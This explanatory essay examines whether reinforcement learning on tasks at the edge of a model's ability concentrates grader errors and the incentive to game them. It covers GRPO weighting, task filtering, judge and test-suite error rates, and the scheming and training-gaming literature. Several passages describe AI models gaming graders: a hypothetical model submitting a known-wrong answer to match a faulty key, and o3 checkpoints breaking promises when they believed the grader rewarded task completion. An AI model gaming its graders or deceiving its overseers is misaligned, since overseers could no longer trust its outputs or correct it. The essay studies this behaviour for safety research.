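# Whether training at the edge of a model's ability concentrates unreliable grading

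## The argument and the ideas it rests on

Reinforcement learning is a stage in training a large language model. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models at mathematics, programming and other work whose results a person or a program can check.

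In the most common training set-ups, a model learns nothing from tasks it always or never solves, so training favours tasks it solves some of the time. Graders also make mistakes and can reward something nobody wanted. If they err most on hard tasks, the tasks that teach a model most may also have the least reliable rewards, and opportunities to earn more reward by gaming the grader than by honest work may cluster among those tasks. A more familiar expectation is that such opportunities increase gradually, as models become more capable than the people and programs that grade them. The parts of the clustering argument come from different authors, most of whom were writing about something else.

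### How a grader trains a model

A language model writes by choosing one fragment of text after another, partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently each time. Its tendencies depend on its parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In a round of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, such as a mathematics problem. A grader gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then compares the attempts and updates the parameters, making attempts that did better than the rest more likely and the others less likely. None of these steps examines why the model wrote what it did. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes this loop and notes that most open reasoning models now depend on it.

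The algorithm learns from differences between attempts, so how much it learns from a task depends on the task's difficulty. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) gives an example: when all eight sampled answers to a problem are wrong, a checker that awards only 0 or 1 returns eight zeros, which leaves no differences to learn from. Eight ones would be just as uninformative. A model's pass rate on a task is the share of its attempts that the grader rewards. This may differ from the true pass rate, which is the share of attempts that are correct. The edge of the model's ability is the range of tasks that it sometimes solves and sometimes fails.

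### What graders get wrong

Gupta and Joshi group automatic graders by what they compare an attempt with. An answer checker extracts the final answer and tests whether it matches an answer key. An execution-based checker runs the attempt, for example by putting a program through a suite of tests. A judge model is a language model that reads the attempt and decides whether it is good enough. People can also grade attempts, and the older literature on gaming mostly concerns human graders.

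A grader can err in two directions. A false positive is a wrong or unintended output that the grader rewards, as when a test suite with gaps passes a broken program. Among the examples that Gupta and Joshi collect are judge models that approved a response consisting of a single colon. A false negative is a correct output that the grader rejects, as when a checker compares strings of characters, finds "0.5" where the key has "1/2", and awards nothing. In symbols, let c be 1 if an output is what the designers wanted and 0 if it is not, and let r be the reward it receives. Then:

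- false-positive rate = P(r = 1 | c = 0)
- false-negative rate = P(r = 0 | c = 1)

Each rate is conditional on whether the answer is correct, so the number of errors in a training run also depends on how often the model is right. The definitions also depend on what the designers wanted. A correct answer reached through flawed steps is a success if they care only about final answers, but Gupta and Joshi point out that it is a false positive if they care about valid reasoning.

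Gupta and Joshi adopt a distinction from Egashira and colleagues between random and systematic grading errors. An error is random if, given whether the output is correct, it does not depend on the task or the response. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A model can learn to produce a keyword that is wrongly rewarded, but random errors give it nothing to learn. An error is exploitable if the model can learn to trigger or predict it and so gain reward.

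### The aligned motive and training-gaming

A model can earn the same high reward for different reasons. It may be disposed to do what the task's designers intended, which is the aligned motive, or it may choose outputs because they will score well in training, which is called training-gaming.

In a 2021 guest post for the blog Cold Takes, Ajeya Cotra sorted the models that training might produce into Saints, which want to help their trainers, Sycophants, which want approval, and Schemers, which have aims of their own and seek approval while it serves them. The following year, Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* introduced the phrase "playing the training game" for making one's behaviour look as desirable as possible to the evaluators while knowingly disregarding their intent whenever it conflicts with reward.

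*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) tightened the definition of a training-gamer to a model that understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims to do well by some component of that process, whether the evidence that the trainers collect about its behaviour, the evaluation of that evidence or the resulting update. Carlsmith compares it to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of good widgets. An engineer who simply enjoys good reviews corresponds to terminal training-gaming, and one who wants the raise that follows corresponds to the instrumental kind. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* has since drawn a further distinction between models that want reward on the current episode and models that want to keep their influence over how the AI behaves in deployment, even if that means getting less reward. During ordinary training, all of these models will usually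 pick the output that scores well.

Carlsmith contrasts the training-gamer with the "training saint", a model that directly pursues whatever the reward process rewards. This is close to the aligned motive, but the two differ when a grader errs consistently, because what earns reward is then no longer what the designers intended. A training saint would still pursue what earns reward, while a model with the aligned motive would follow the designers' intention and accept a lower reward. Carlsmith accepts that a training saint can end up misaligned if its trainers specify the wrong goal.

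A model can also benefit from a bad grader without being a training-gamer. If a judge model gives higher scores to answers that open with a certain phrase, reinforcement can make the phrase a habit even in a model that has no concept of a judge. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make this distinction by calling a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends causally on what it believes the grader prefers. Experimenters can test for this dependence without relying on the model's own account of its reasons.

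### Divergent episodes

In the simplest case, an episode is one attempt at a task together with the reward it earns. Redwood Research defines it more exactly as a set of actions that share a reward, so a model that gets one reward for solving a problem and a separate reward for checking its solution completes two episodes. A divergent episode is one in which the aligned motive and training-gaming would lead to different outputs.

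Suppose a training set includes the problem of integrating (ln x)²/(1 + x²) from zero to infinity. The answer is π³/8. Substituting x = eᵘ turns the problem into one half of the integral of u²/cosh u over the real line, and that second integral equals π³/4. Whoever compiled the answer key forgot the factor of one half, so the key contains π³/4. The model calculates π³/8, but it also notices that the factor is easy to forget and correctly guesses what the key contains.

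The designers wanted the value of the integral, so a model with the aligned motive would submit π³/8, while a training-gaming model would submit π³/4. The checker gives the right answer 0 and the wrong answer 1, which is a false negative and a false positive on the same task. If six of eight attempts end in π³/8 and two in π³/4, the rewards differ, and the update makes the wrong answer more likely next time.

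Small changes to the example would make both motives lead to the same answer. If the key is correct, both lead to π³/8. If the key has a misprint that the model cannot guess, a training-gamer has no better option than the true value, so every attempt earns 0 and the model learns nothing from the task. A model might also drop the factor of one half by accident and be rewarded for it, so a rewarded wrong answer is not by itself evidence of gaming.

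Cotra describes the same structure with human evaluators in place of the answer key. When the evaluators are mistaken and the model knows better, it predictably gets less reward for honesty than for repeating what they believe. Cotra's example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that discovers the Earth goes round the Sun.

Most episodes are presumably not like this. A model that aims to solve an equation and a model that aims for a high score will both solve the equation, so they receive identical rewards and training favours neither. In Cotra's simpler example from image recognition, a neural network is shown many red objects of one shape, all labelled "thneeb". It may learn to recognise the colour, although the programmers expected it to learn the shape. Both rules fit every training image, and only an object with just one of the two features would distinguish them.

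Højmark and colleagues separated two possible motives by setting what a grader rewards against what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They took checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from a run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on synthetic documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Each copy was given a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader favoured honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The experimenters had to create the conflict by planting false beliefs,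 so the result shows how models respond to divergence but not how much divergence ordinary training contains.

When the grader's judgment in an episode departs from the developers' intent, Højmark and colleagues write, the gradient (the direction in which the update moves the parameters) pushes against the intended action. Such episodes therefore favour playing the training game over straightforward honesty. Cotra concludes from this asymmetry that honesty can at best tie, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could realise that dishonesty would earn more reward. A few such situations are enough to give playing the training game the higher expected reward.

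*clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. If a model stayed close to what its developers wanted by following the grader's preferences, it loses that guide when no grader is present.

### The argument in five links

The clustering argument says where divergent episodes should be found, and what models will do when they meet them. It has five links:

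1. Selection: training learns only from tasks on which different attempts earn different rewards, so most of the learning comes from the edge of the model's ability.
2. Grader error: answer keys, test suites and judges go wrong more often on hard tasks, and so more often at the edge than on tasks the model has mastered.
3. Survival into the gradient: enough of these errors give different rewards to different attempts at the same task. An error that fails every attempt alike, or passes every attempt alike, teaches nothing.
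4. Incentive: some of the surviving errors are exploitable, and the output they reward differs from the intended one, so that gaming earns more than honest work.
5. Behaviour: models do in fact find and use these opportunities, and do so more on hard tasks than on easy ones.

If the links on selection, grader error, survival and incentive all hold, divergent episodes are concentrated around the edge of the model's ability. Whether that changes the model depends on its behaviour, since an opportunity that no attempt takes cannot earn a reward. Any of the links can also fail on its own. For example, random grading errors might be common at the edge and survive into the gradient without giving a training-gamer anything to exploit.

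The argument linking selection to grader error assumes that the problems the current model often fails are, at least some of the time, also the ones where the person writing the answer key or tests is likely to make a mistake. These are different kinds of difficulty. For example, a small model may fail at a long multiplication even though the answer key is beyond doubt.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a simple behavioural mechanism. If a model cannot yet solve the problems in its training set, but part of the reward is for format, such as putting the final number in a box, it learns the format quickly. Its format reward climbs towards the maximum while its accuracy stays near zero, because the format reward was the only reward it could earn. The model need not have a motive, since a habit would produce the same curves. The mechanism suggests why hard tasks might be special, since reward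 for correct answers is scarce on them and any other source of reward counts for more.

### The smooth picture

The rival account starts with the capability gap, which is how far the model's ability exceeds that of the people or models that grade it. Cotra illustrates it with an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can set interviews and work trials, but any capable candidate can see through them, and the child cannot tell good answers from ones that merely sound good. In Cotra's later essay, the gap widens as copies of a powerful model take over scientific research, until the researchers watching them are like someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of the next three centuries.

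As the gap widens, the model should notice more of its graders' mistakes, and the graders should catch fewer of its tricks. Divergent episodes would then become more common across the range of tasks. This gradual rise is an inference from Cotra's story, since she doesn't plot one and expects some conflict between honesty and reward even while humans remain in firm control. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly predicts that rewarding only intended behaviour will get harder as companies train on more difficult tasks, which fits either picture.

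The capability gap compares a model with its graders, whereas the edge of ability compares it with its tasks, so either can occur without the other. A middling model that solves the integral above half the time can meet a wrong answer key written by someone far better at mathematics, and the episode diverges even though there is no capability gap in the model's favour. A model far more capable than its graders might find a task easy and still see that a misleading report would please them more than an accurate one.

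The two pictures imply different results for the same training run. If divergence clusters, the share of divergent episodes should peak at intermediate pass rates, and the peak should move to new tasks as the model improves. A developer could reduce the peak by changing which tasks enter training or by repairing the keys for the tasks at the edge. If divergence follows the capability gap, the share should be roughly the same across pass rates for any one model and should rise with each generation of models, unless the graders improve as fast as the models do.

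## How training selects tasks the model sometimes solves

When the common algorithms calculate an update, they give no weight to tasks on which every attempt earns the same reward. Developers strengthen this effect by removing tasks on which they expect identical rewards, since generating attempts takes most of the computing time.

### Why equal rewards give no gradient

The standard formula belongs to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to a paper called DeepSeekMath. The model makes a group of G attempts at one task, and they earn rewards R₁ to R_G. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage, a number that sets how much more or less likely the update makes that attempt:

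Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the example of the integral with a faulty answer key, two of eight attempts matched the key, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the two wrong answers therefore gets an advantage of +1.73, and each of the six right answers gets −0.58.

If all eight rewards had been equal, every numerator and the standard deviation would be zero. The fraction would then be undefined, and in practice the software sets the advantages to zero.

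Eight wrong answers can still produce an update if a bonus for format makes their total rewards differ, as in *What Broke & Why*. Some versions of GRPO also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point, and that penalty can change the parameters even when rewards are equal. Other variants compare each attempt with a fixed constant instead of the group mean, so eight failures produce an update.

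A group whose rewards differ is a gradient-carrying group. If a task has pass rate p and the attempts are independent, all G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G. The remaining probability is the chance of a gradient-carrying group:

P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Reward variance, p(1 − p) | Chance of a mixed group, 8 attempts | Chance of a mixed group, 16 attempts |
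|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 99% | 0.010 | 8% | 15% |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 34% | 56% |
| 10% or 90% | 0.090 | 57% | 81% |
| 25% or 75% | 0.188 | 90% | 99% |
| 50% | 0.250 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Uniform groups are common in practice. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a dataset that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each of 215,608 problems in 64 attempts. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be uniform, and found 43% when they drew such groups from the recorded attempts. Larger groups reduce this share, but 17% of groups of 64 would still be uniform, mostly because the model had solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its attempts and 7.2% in all of them.

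### How much each task contributes

A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has variance p(1 − p), which is half the chance that two random attempts earn different rewards. Two attempts are most likely to differ when passes and failures are equally common, so the variance is highest at a pass rate of one half and falls to zero at pass rates of 0 and 1.

The size of an update follows a similar curve. If k of the G attempts pass, Bay and Yearick prove that one GRPO update from the task is

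g = σ(s̄₊ − s̄₋), where σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

The term s̄₊ is the average direction in which to move the parameters to make the passing attempts more likely, and s̄₋ is the same average for the failing attempts. With eight attempts, σ is 0.50 when four pass and 0.33 when one passes. A group with one pass therefore gets about two thirds of the weight of an evenly split group. Rarely solved tasks contribute less mainly because every attempt fails in most of their groups. Averaged over all groups of eight, the weight at a pass rate of 5% is about a quarter of the weight at 50%.

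The update depends on both the weight σ and the distance between s̄₊ and s̄₋, which can also vary from task to task. Bay and Yearick checked their predictions in a simulation that replaced the language model with one adjustable number per task, which fixes that distance at 1. How the distance varies with difficulty in a real model remains to be measured.

Other algorithms weight tasks differently. Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by σ, gives each task a weight of σ², which favours evenly split groups more strongly. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the company Zyphra trained mostly with MaxRL, which divides by the group's mean reward. The same algebra gives a weight of 1 − μ whenever at least one attempt passes, so a task has a weight of 15/16 if the model solves it once in 16 attempts and 1/16 if it solves it 15 times.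 Averaged over groups of 16, the weight is greatest at a pass rate of about 17%.

GRPO gives the most influence to tasks the model solves about half the time, while MaxRL gives the most to tasks it usually fails. If graders do err more on hard tasks, MaxRL gives those errors more influence than GRPO does.

### Dropping uniform groups during training

A uniform group, in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, takes as much compute to generate as a mixed one. In *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model solved more and more tasks on every attempt as it improved, so fewer tasks in each batch contributed to the update and the update became noisier. The paper introduced a remedy called dynamic sampling, in which the system generates more groups than it needs, each with 16 attempts, discards the uniform ones, and continues until the batch is full.

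Their model, built on Qwen2.5-32B, scored 42% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition without dynamic sampling and 50% with it. The team added its techniques one at a time, with dynamic sampling last, so the eight-point gain is its effect on top of the others, not its effect alone. Dynamic sampling required more attempts per batch but fewer training steps, and total training time changed little. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling had to generate 3.5 times as many groups as it used.

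The method is still in use. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on it, and Washbourne and colleagues used it for ZAYA1-8B. *Logics-STEM* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that excludes a task when its group's mean score is below 0.1 or above 0.95. With groups of eight and rewards of 0 or 1, mean scores are multiples of 0.125, so these thresholds exclude a task exactly when all eight attempts get the same reward.

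### Filtering tasks before training

A developer can instead measure pass rates before training and use only tasks whose rates fall within a chosen band. The simplest rule, used in *Act Wisely* (2026), keeps a task if some of eight attempts pass and some fail. *VeriGraph* (2026) also makes eight attempts but keeps tasks with pass rates from 0.1 to 0.8, or one to six passes. For its open-ended tasks, a judge model decides what counts as a pass, so the filter depends on the same kind of grader as the training does.

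Some filters select tasks with intermediate pass rates. *Accurate, Interdisciplinary and Transparent Structure-property Understanding with Deep Native Structural Reasoning* (2026) ranks scientific tasks by how close their pass rate is to 0.5, keeps the closest 2,000 of each kind, and then also applies dynamic sampling. *QUBRIC* (2026) keeps tasks with pass rates of 20–50%. Its stated reasons are that the model learns easier tasks almost at once, while tasks with very low pass rates rarely earn a reward and are "disproportionately noisy".

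*QUBRIC* also compares this 20–50% band with bands of 10–30% and 40–60%. The 20–50% band gave the best scores on both parts of ArenaHard, a general benchmark, and the 40–60% band gave the best score on a legal benchmark. The 10–30% band, the hardest, did worst overall, but it contained only 3,500 tasks, while the others had about 8,000 each, so its lower scores could be due to difficulty, less data, or both.

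Developers disagree about whether to train on tasks that the model has never solved. *AgentOmnia* (2026) samples evenly across measured success rates from 0% to 80%, which keeps unsolved tasks in the training set, where they can start to contribute once the model improves. In *Aligning Thoughts with Answers* (2026), where the model had to locate objects in images, training only on unsolved tasks gave 61.7% accuracy after 500 steps, compared with 64.5% for training on a random sample. The paper's final recipe excludes tasks on which every attempt failed and draws hard, medium and easy tasks in the ratio 1:6:3.

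Some filters use attempts by models other than the one being trained. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) selects programming problems using attempts by CodeLlama for one dataset, and by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for another. Such a filter finds tasks at the edge of another model's ability, which may differ from those at the edge of the trained model's ability.

These examples all come from published research, so they are weaker evidence about the largest laboratories, which often keep such details private. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that OpenAI's and DeepSeek's accounts of their reasoning models left out key parts of the training.

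### Following the model as it improves

A filter applied only once goes out of date, because training makes hard tasks easy. *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026) filters tasks in advance rather than using dynamic sampling, for efficiency, but repeats the filtering during training with newer versions of the model. *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) selects tasks in two stages, and most tasks that pass the first stage but fail the second are relatively easy. The paper therefore concludes that a task's past results are an unreliable basis for filtering.

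*HEAPA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a running score for each task and divides the pool into a harder and an easier part. It draws most of each batch from tasks near the boundary between the two. The developer sets what fraction of the pool counts as hard, so the boundary need not lie at a pass rate of one half. In a pool of very difficult tasks, it would fall among tasks that the model usually fails. The system also has the model write new tasks near the boundary, and a second model supplies the answers that the grader will use for those tasks.

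ZAYA1-8B combines a filter with a scheduler. The first stage of its reinforcement learning used 84,604 mathematics problems, puzzles and related tasks with prior pass rates of at most 0.75, and most were well below that limit. The second stage used 400 environments, which are programs that generate problems at an adjustable difficulty d and check the answers. Before training on them, Washbourne and colleagues searched for the difficulty at which the model would pass half the time. They assumed that the pass rate falls along an S-shaped curve as difficulty rises:

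p = 1 / (1 + e^((d − m)/s))

The pass rate is one half when d equals m, and s controls how gradually it falls. The search keeps many candidate pairs of m and s for each environment. It picks one pair, tests the model near the difficulty that pair implies, and gives more weight to the pairs that predicted the result well. An attempt is most informative about m when the pass rate is one half, because its information is proportional to p(1 − p).

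During training, the scheduler adjusts the difficulty after each group of 16 attempts:

- If more than 70% of the attempts pass, the difficulty rises by one.
- If none pass, it falls by one.
- Otherwise it stays the same.

Twelve passes are enough to raise the difficulty, and a single pass keeps it from falling. An environment can therefore stay at a setting the model rarely solves, where MaxRL gives the few successes a large weight.

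The scheduler keeps the model at the edge of its ability by giving it problems that are harder in absolute terms. The clustering argument depends on this, since a fixed set of easy problems would not lead a model towards tasks that are difficult to grade. Grading can also become less exact, because the environments compare an answer with the optimal solution where they can compute one and otherwise with a reasonable heuristic. Washbourne and colleagues mention that stable training took substantial work on the graders.

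### How reliable a measured pass rate is

A pass rate from eight attempts is a rough estimate. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (Chakma, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an earlier claim that some problems are unlearnable, meaning that a model sometimes solves them but barely improves with training. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, was trained on 1,023 mathematics problems in five separate runs with eight attempts per problem. The earlier method excluded problems that never earned a reward in training, which in this case were 218 problems. A later evaluation with 128 attempts per problem produced at least one correct answer to 116 of them. Eight attempts can easily miss rare successes, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt will fail all eight 92% of the time.

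They also tested whether difficulty labels can be reproduced. They called a problem hard if its measured pass rate was at most about 10%, and compared the sets of hard problems that two independent evaluations of the same model would produce. They measured agreement as the number of problems in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The expected agreement is 0.63 with eight attempts per problem and 0.73 with 16. Reaching 0.90 would take about 242 attempts per problem.

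These figures come from a statistical model of the pass rates. Chakma and colleagues recorded its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data, and both measurements fell within the predicted ranges. The figures apply only to one small model and one set of problems. Most of the disagreement is over problems near the threshold, so a dataset with fewer of them would need fewer attempts.

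This noise matters most for filters applied in advance, because they use one set of attempts to predict the results of another. A filter that makes eight attempts and drops every task with no passes discards a task with a 5% pass rate about two times in three, and keeps a task with a 1% pass rate about one time in 13. It therefore keeps some very hard tasks and drops many moderately hard ones. Dynamic sampling avoids this problem because it checks the same attempts that the update uses.

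The study also found that the hardest problems seldom contributed to training. Problems labelled "unlearnable" produced a gradient-carrying group in an average of 2.14 training steps per run, compared with 3.13 for those labelled learnable and 5.26 for easy ones. When the hard problems did contribute, GRPO's division by the standard deviation scaled up their advantages by about 17% more than those of easy problems, too little to make up for contributing less often. Most of the model's learning therefore came from problems well short of the hardest in the set, and a grader that fails only on the hardest problems would have had limited influence on this model.

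Unstable labels may not change the trained model much. Chakma and colleagues compared two versions of the exclusion rule, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. The resulting models differed by less than one percentage point in accuracy on new problems, but the experiment was too small to show that the choice of rule makes no difference.

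## Where graders make more mistakes as tasks get harder

Studies of grading errors measure difficulty in different ways. Some use the average pass rate of many models, some use the time a programmer would need, and some compare early and late rounds of a process in which tasks get harder. Selecting tasks at the edge of a model's ability depends on another measure, the pass rate of the model being trained.

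In most of the available studies, judge models without an answer key make more mistakes on harder tasks, and majority-vote labels are wrong more often. The evidence on test suites is more limited, and there is little reason to expect simple answer checkers to get worse with difficulty.

### Judges without an answer key

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested how well language models judge answers without an answer key. They had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, drawn from 12 benchmarks, and then judge the solutions. A judge saw a problem and one solution, wrote out its reasoning and marked the solution correct or incorrect. The researchers scored the judges against the known answers.

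Gupta and Joshi defined a problem's difficulty as the average pass rate of the 15 models, with 64 attempts per model, and divided the problems into four equal groups. Judges rejected correct answers more often as problems got harder, from 0.6% in the easiest quarter to 49.0% in the hardest. The rejection rate rose with difficulty in all three subject areas and for every family of models. The rate at which judges accepted wrong answers showed no consistent trend with difficulty.

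The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. On hard problems their own answer was more likely to be wrong, so they rejected correct solutions that disagreed with it. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for this mistake in GPT-4o's verdicts, and found it in 39.1% of its wrongful rejections on hard problems. The mistake is therefore common, but more than half of those rejections remain unexplained.

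Two other judges, versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict, rejected correct answers and accepted wrong ones more often on hard problems. The lack of a trend in false positives may therefore be specific to judges that reason briefly.

Even a constant false-positive rate produces more false positives on hard tasks, because the model gives more wrong answers there. Suppose a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers at every difficulty and rejects correct answers at the two rates above. On an easy task that the model gets right 90% of the time, about 2% of the rewarded answers are wrong. On a hard task that it gets right 20% of the time, 61% of them are wrong.

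The strength of the model being judged had a larger effect on false positives than difficulty did. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as judge, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model attempted the same problems, so differences in difficulty do not explain the gap. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic errors, while stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. This result supports the view that a fixed judge gradually misses more errors as the model improves, even if the tasks stay the same.

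More capable judges were better overall but hardly better on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Guessing scores 0.5. On mathematics problems with an average pass rate of 10–30%, scores levelled off at about 0.65 as judges became more capable. Even the best judges solved such problems no more than about 60% of the time. Newer models can solve many of these problems, so the difficulty at which judges fail has probably risen.

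The clustering argument depends on where that level lies relative to the edge of the trained model's ability. A small model may sometimes fail on problems that GPT-4o solves easily, and a judge like GPT-4o would then make few mistakes at the small model's edge. If the trained model is about as capable as its judge, the judge is likely to get wrong the same problems that the model often fails.

### Judging long proofs

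Olympiad proofs are a harder test for graders, since every step has to be right and there is often no final answer to compare. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent competition problems and 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts marked each of the 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or wasn't sufficiently justified. They judged 58% of the steps correct. The researchers then had 29 models mark the same steps.

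A problem can be very hard for a model to solve without being equally hard for it to grade. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 4 fully correct solutions out of 72, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 78% when judging whether whole solutions were correct. GPT-5 reached 90%. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%, so these scores are not directly comparable with a success rate at writing proofs, but both are well above that baseline.

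Weaker judges marked nearly every step correct. GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56% on individual steps, which is the average of the share of correct steps it accepted and the share of incorrect steps it rejected. The harmonic mean of those two rates was 25%. These scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and about 86% of incorrect ones.

The opposite happened on problems with short answers, where difficulty mainly led judges to reject correct work. One possible reason is that a judge can compare a short answer with its own but can't do this for most steps in a proof, so it accepts whatever looks plausible. Training on proofs with a weak judge would then produce false positives, which give a model more to exploit than false negatives do.

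*Hard2Verify* contains only difficult problems, so finding a trend requires comparing it with another benchmark. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a model trained to score reasoning steps, scored 78.3 at finding the first error in a solution on ProcessBench, an earlier benchmark, and 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. *Hard2Verify* has harder problems, but it also uses solutions by stronger models, and Zhou and colleagues found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. Either difference could account for much of the drop.

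Several other judges do worse on hard material. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which general-purpose models lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost about 8.

### Test suites

SWE-bench is a family of benchmarks built from changes that programmers made to real software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and edits the code. It succeeds if the edited code passes hidden tests taken from the original change. These benchmarks measure finished models, but developers can train models on tasks with the same structure.

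SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks that human reviewers screened for quality. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of them that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. The tests required a particular implementation in 35.5% of the audited tasks and checked for features that the description left out in 18.8%. For example, the tests for one task import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

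These flaws produce false negatives, but the audit does not show that they become more common as tasks get harder. Tests that reject correct work make models fail, so they will be common in any sample of failures. Suppose 82 of the 500 tasks have unfair tests, spread evenly over easy and hard problems, and o3 fails all 82. Suppose it also fails 56 tasks with sound tests because they are too hard for it. An audit of these 138 failures would find flawed tests in 59.4%, the same share OpenAI found, even though the flaws were unrelated to difficulty. The audit would also miss most tests that are too lenient, because models usually pass those tasks.

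To show whether grading errors increase with difficulty, an audit must include tasks that models pass and measure difficulty without relying on the tests. The original screening, described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), did both. Three developers from a pool of 93 reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen tasks and estimated how long the solution would take to write if the task had no flaws. OpenAI discarded the 68.3% of tasks in which any reviewer found a serious problem. From the rest, it kept as many tasks estimated at over an hour as it could and filled the remaining places in the benchmark at random.

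OpenAI did not publish removal rates by difficulty, but its other figures allow an estimate, on the assumption that the 45 long tasks in the final set were all that survived the screening:

| Estimated time to write a solution | Tasks reviewed | Tasks that survived | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under an hour | about 1,322 | about 494 | 63% |
| Over an hour | about 377 | 45 | 88% |

This is the best evidence here that tests for harder programming tasks are less reliable. But reviewers may object more readily to tasks they find hard to follow, and tasks were removed for vague descriptions as well as unfair tests. Flaws were also common among short tasks, and models' scores rose within difficulty categories after OpenAI removed the flawed tasks.

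OpenAI later recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as potentially broken. Human-supervised AI agents confirmed 200 of these (27% of the 731) and human engineers confirmed 249 (34%); OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. The filter relied partly on models' failed attempts, so it may have been more likely to flag tasks that models fail. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about an independent audit of the full set, puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. Neither source breaks its estimate down by difficulty.

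Models sometimes pass broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so if 27–34% of tasks are broken, at least 8–14% of the benchmark must be broken tasks that a model passed. Some of these tasks have low-coverage tests, which accept incomplete solutions. The agents chose low coverage as the main flaw in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, and the engineers chose it in 9.4%.

Models may also pass unfair tests by recalling or guessing the requirements. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description did not clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the software had introduced this parameter in about the right version and noted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. Like the model that guesses the faulty answer key in the integral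 example, it used knowledge of what the grader would probably accept. But the parameter was a real feature of the software, so including it did not make the solution wrong.

Errors in answer keys and reference solutions are also common, but published error rates rarely separate easy tasks from hard ones. Gupta and Joshi, for example, cite errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded steps from math solutions.

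### Labels from majority votes

Some training methods use questions that have no answer key. In *R-Zero* (2025), one copy of a model, the Challenger, writes questions, and another, the Solver, answers each one several times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the label, and its later attempts earn a reward if they match it. The Challenger learns to write harder questions as the Solver improves.

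The share of correct labels in *R-Zero* fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. As VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling* explains, these figures come from a comparison with a stronger language model, which may also make more mistakes on the later questions. Heakl, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models*, cite a similar decline, from 72% to 61%, for a system that asks questions about images. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) checked labels against answers that people had verified. Without the paper's own improvements, accuracy fell from 83% in the first round to 65% in the fifth, so the decline in *R-Zero* is unlikely to be only an artefact of using a model to check the labels. On the same fifth-round questions, one of the improvements raised accuracy to 72%, and another added 3 points.

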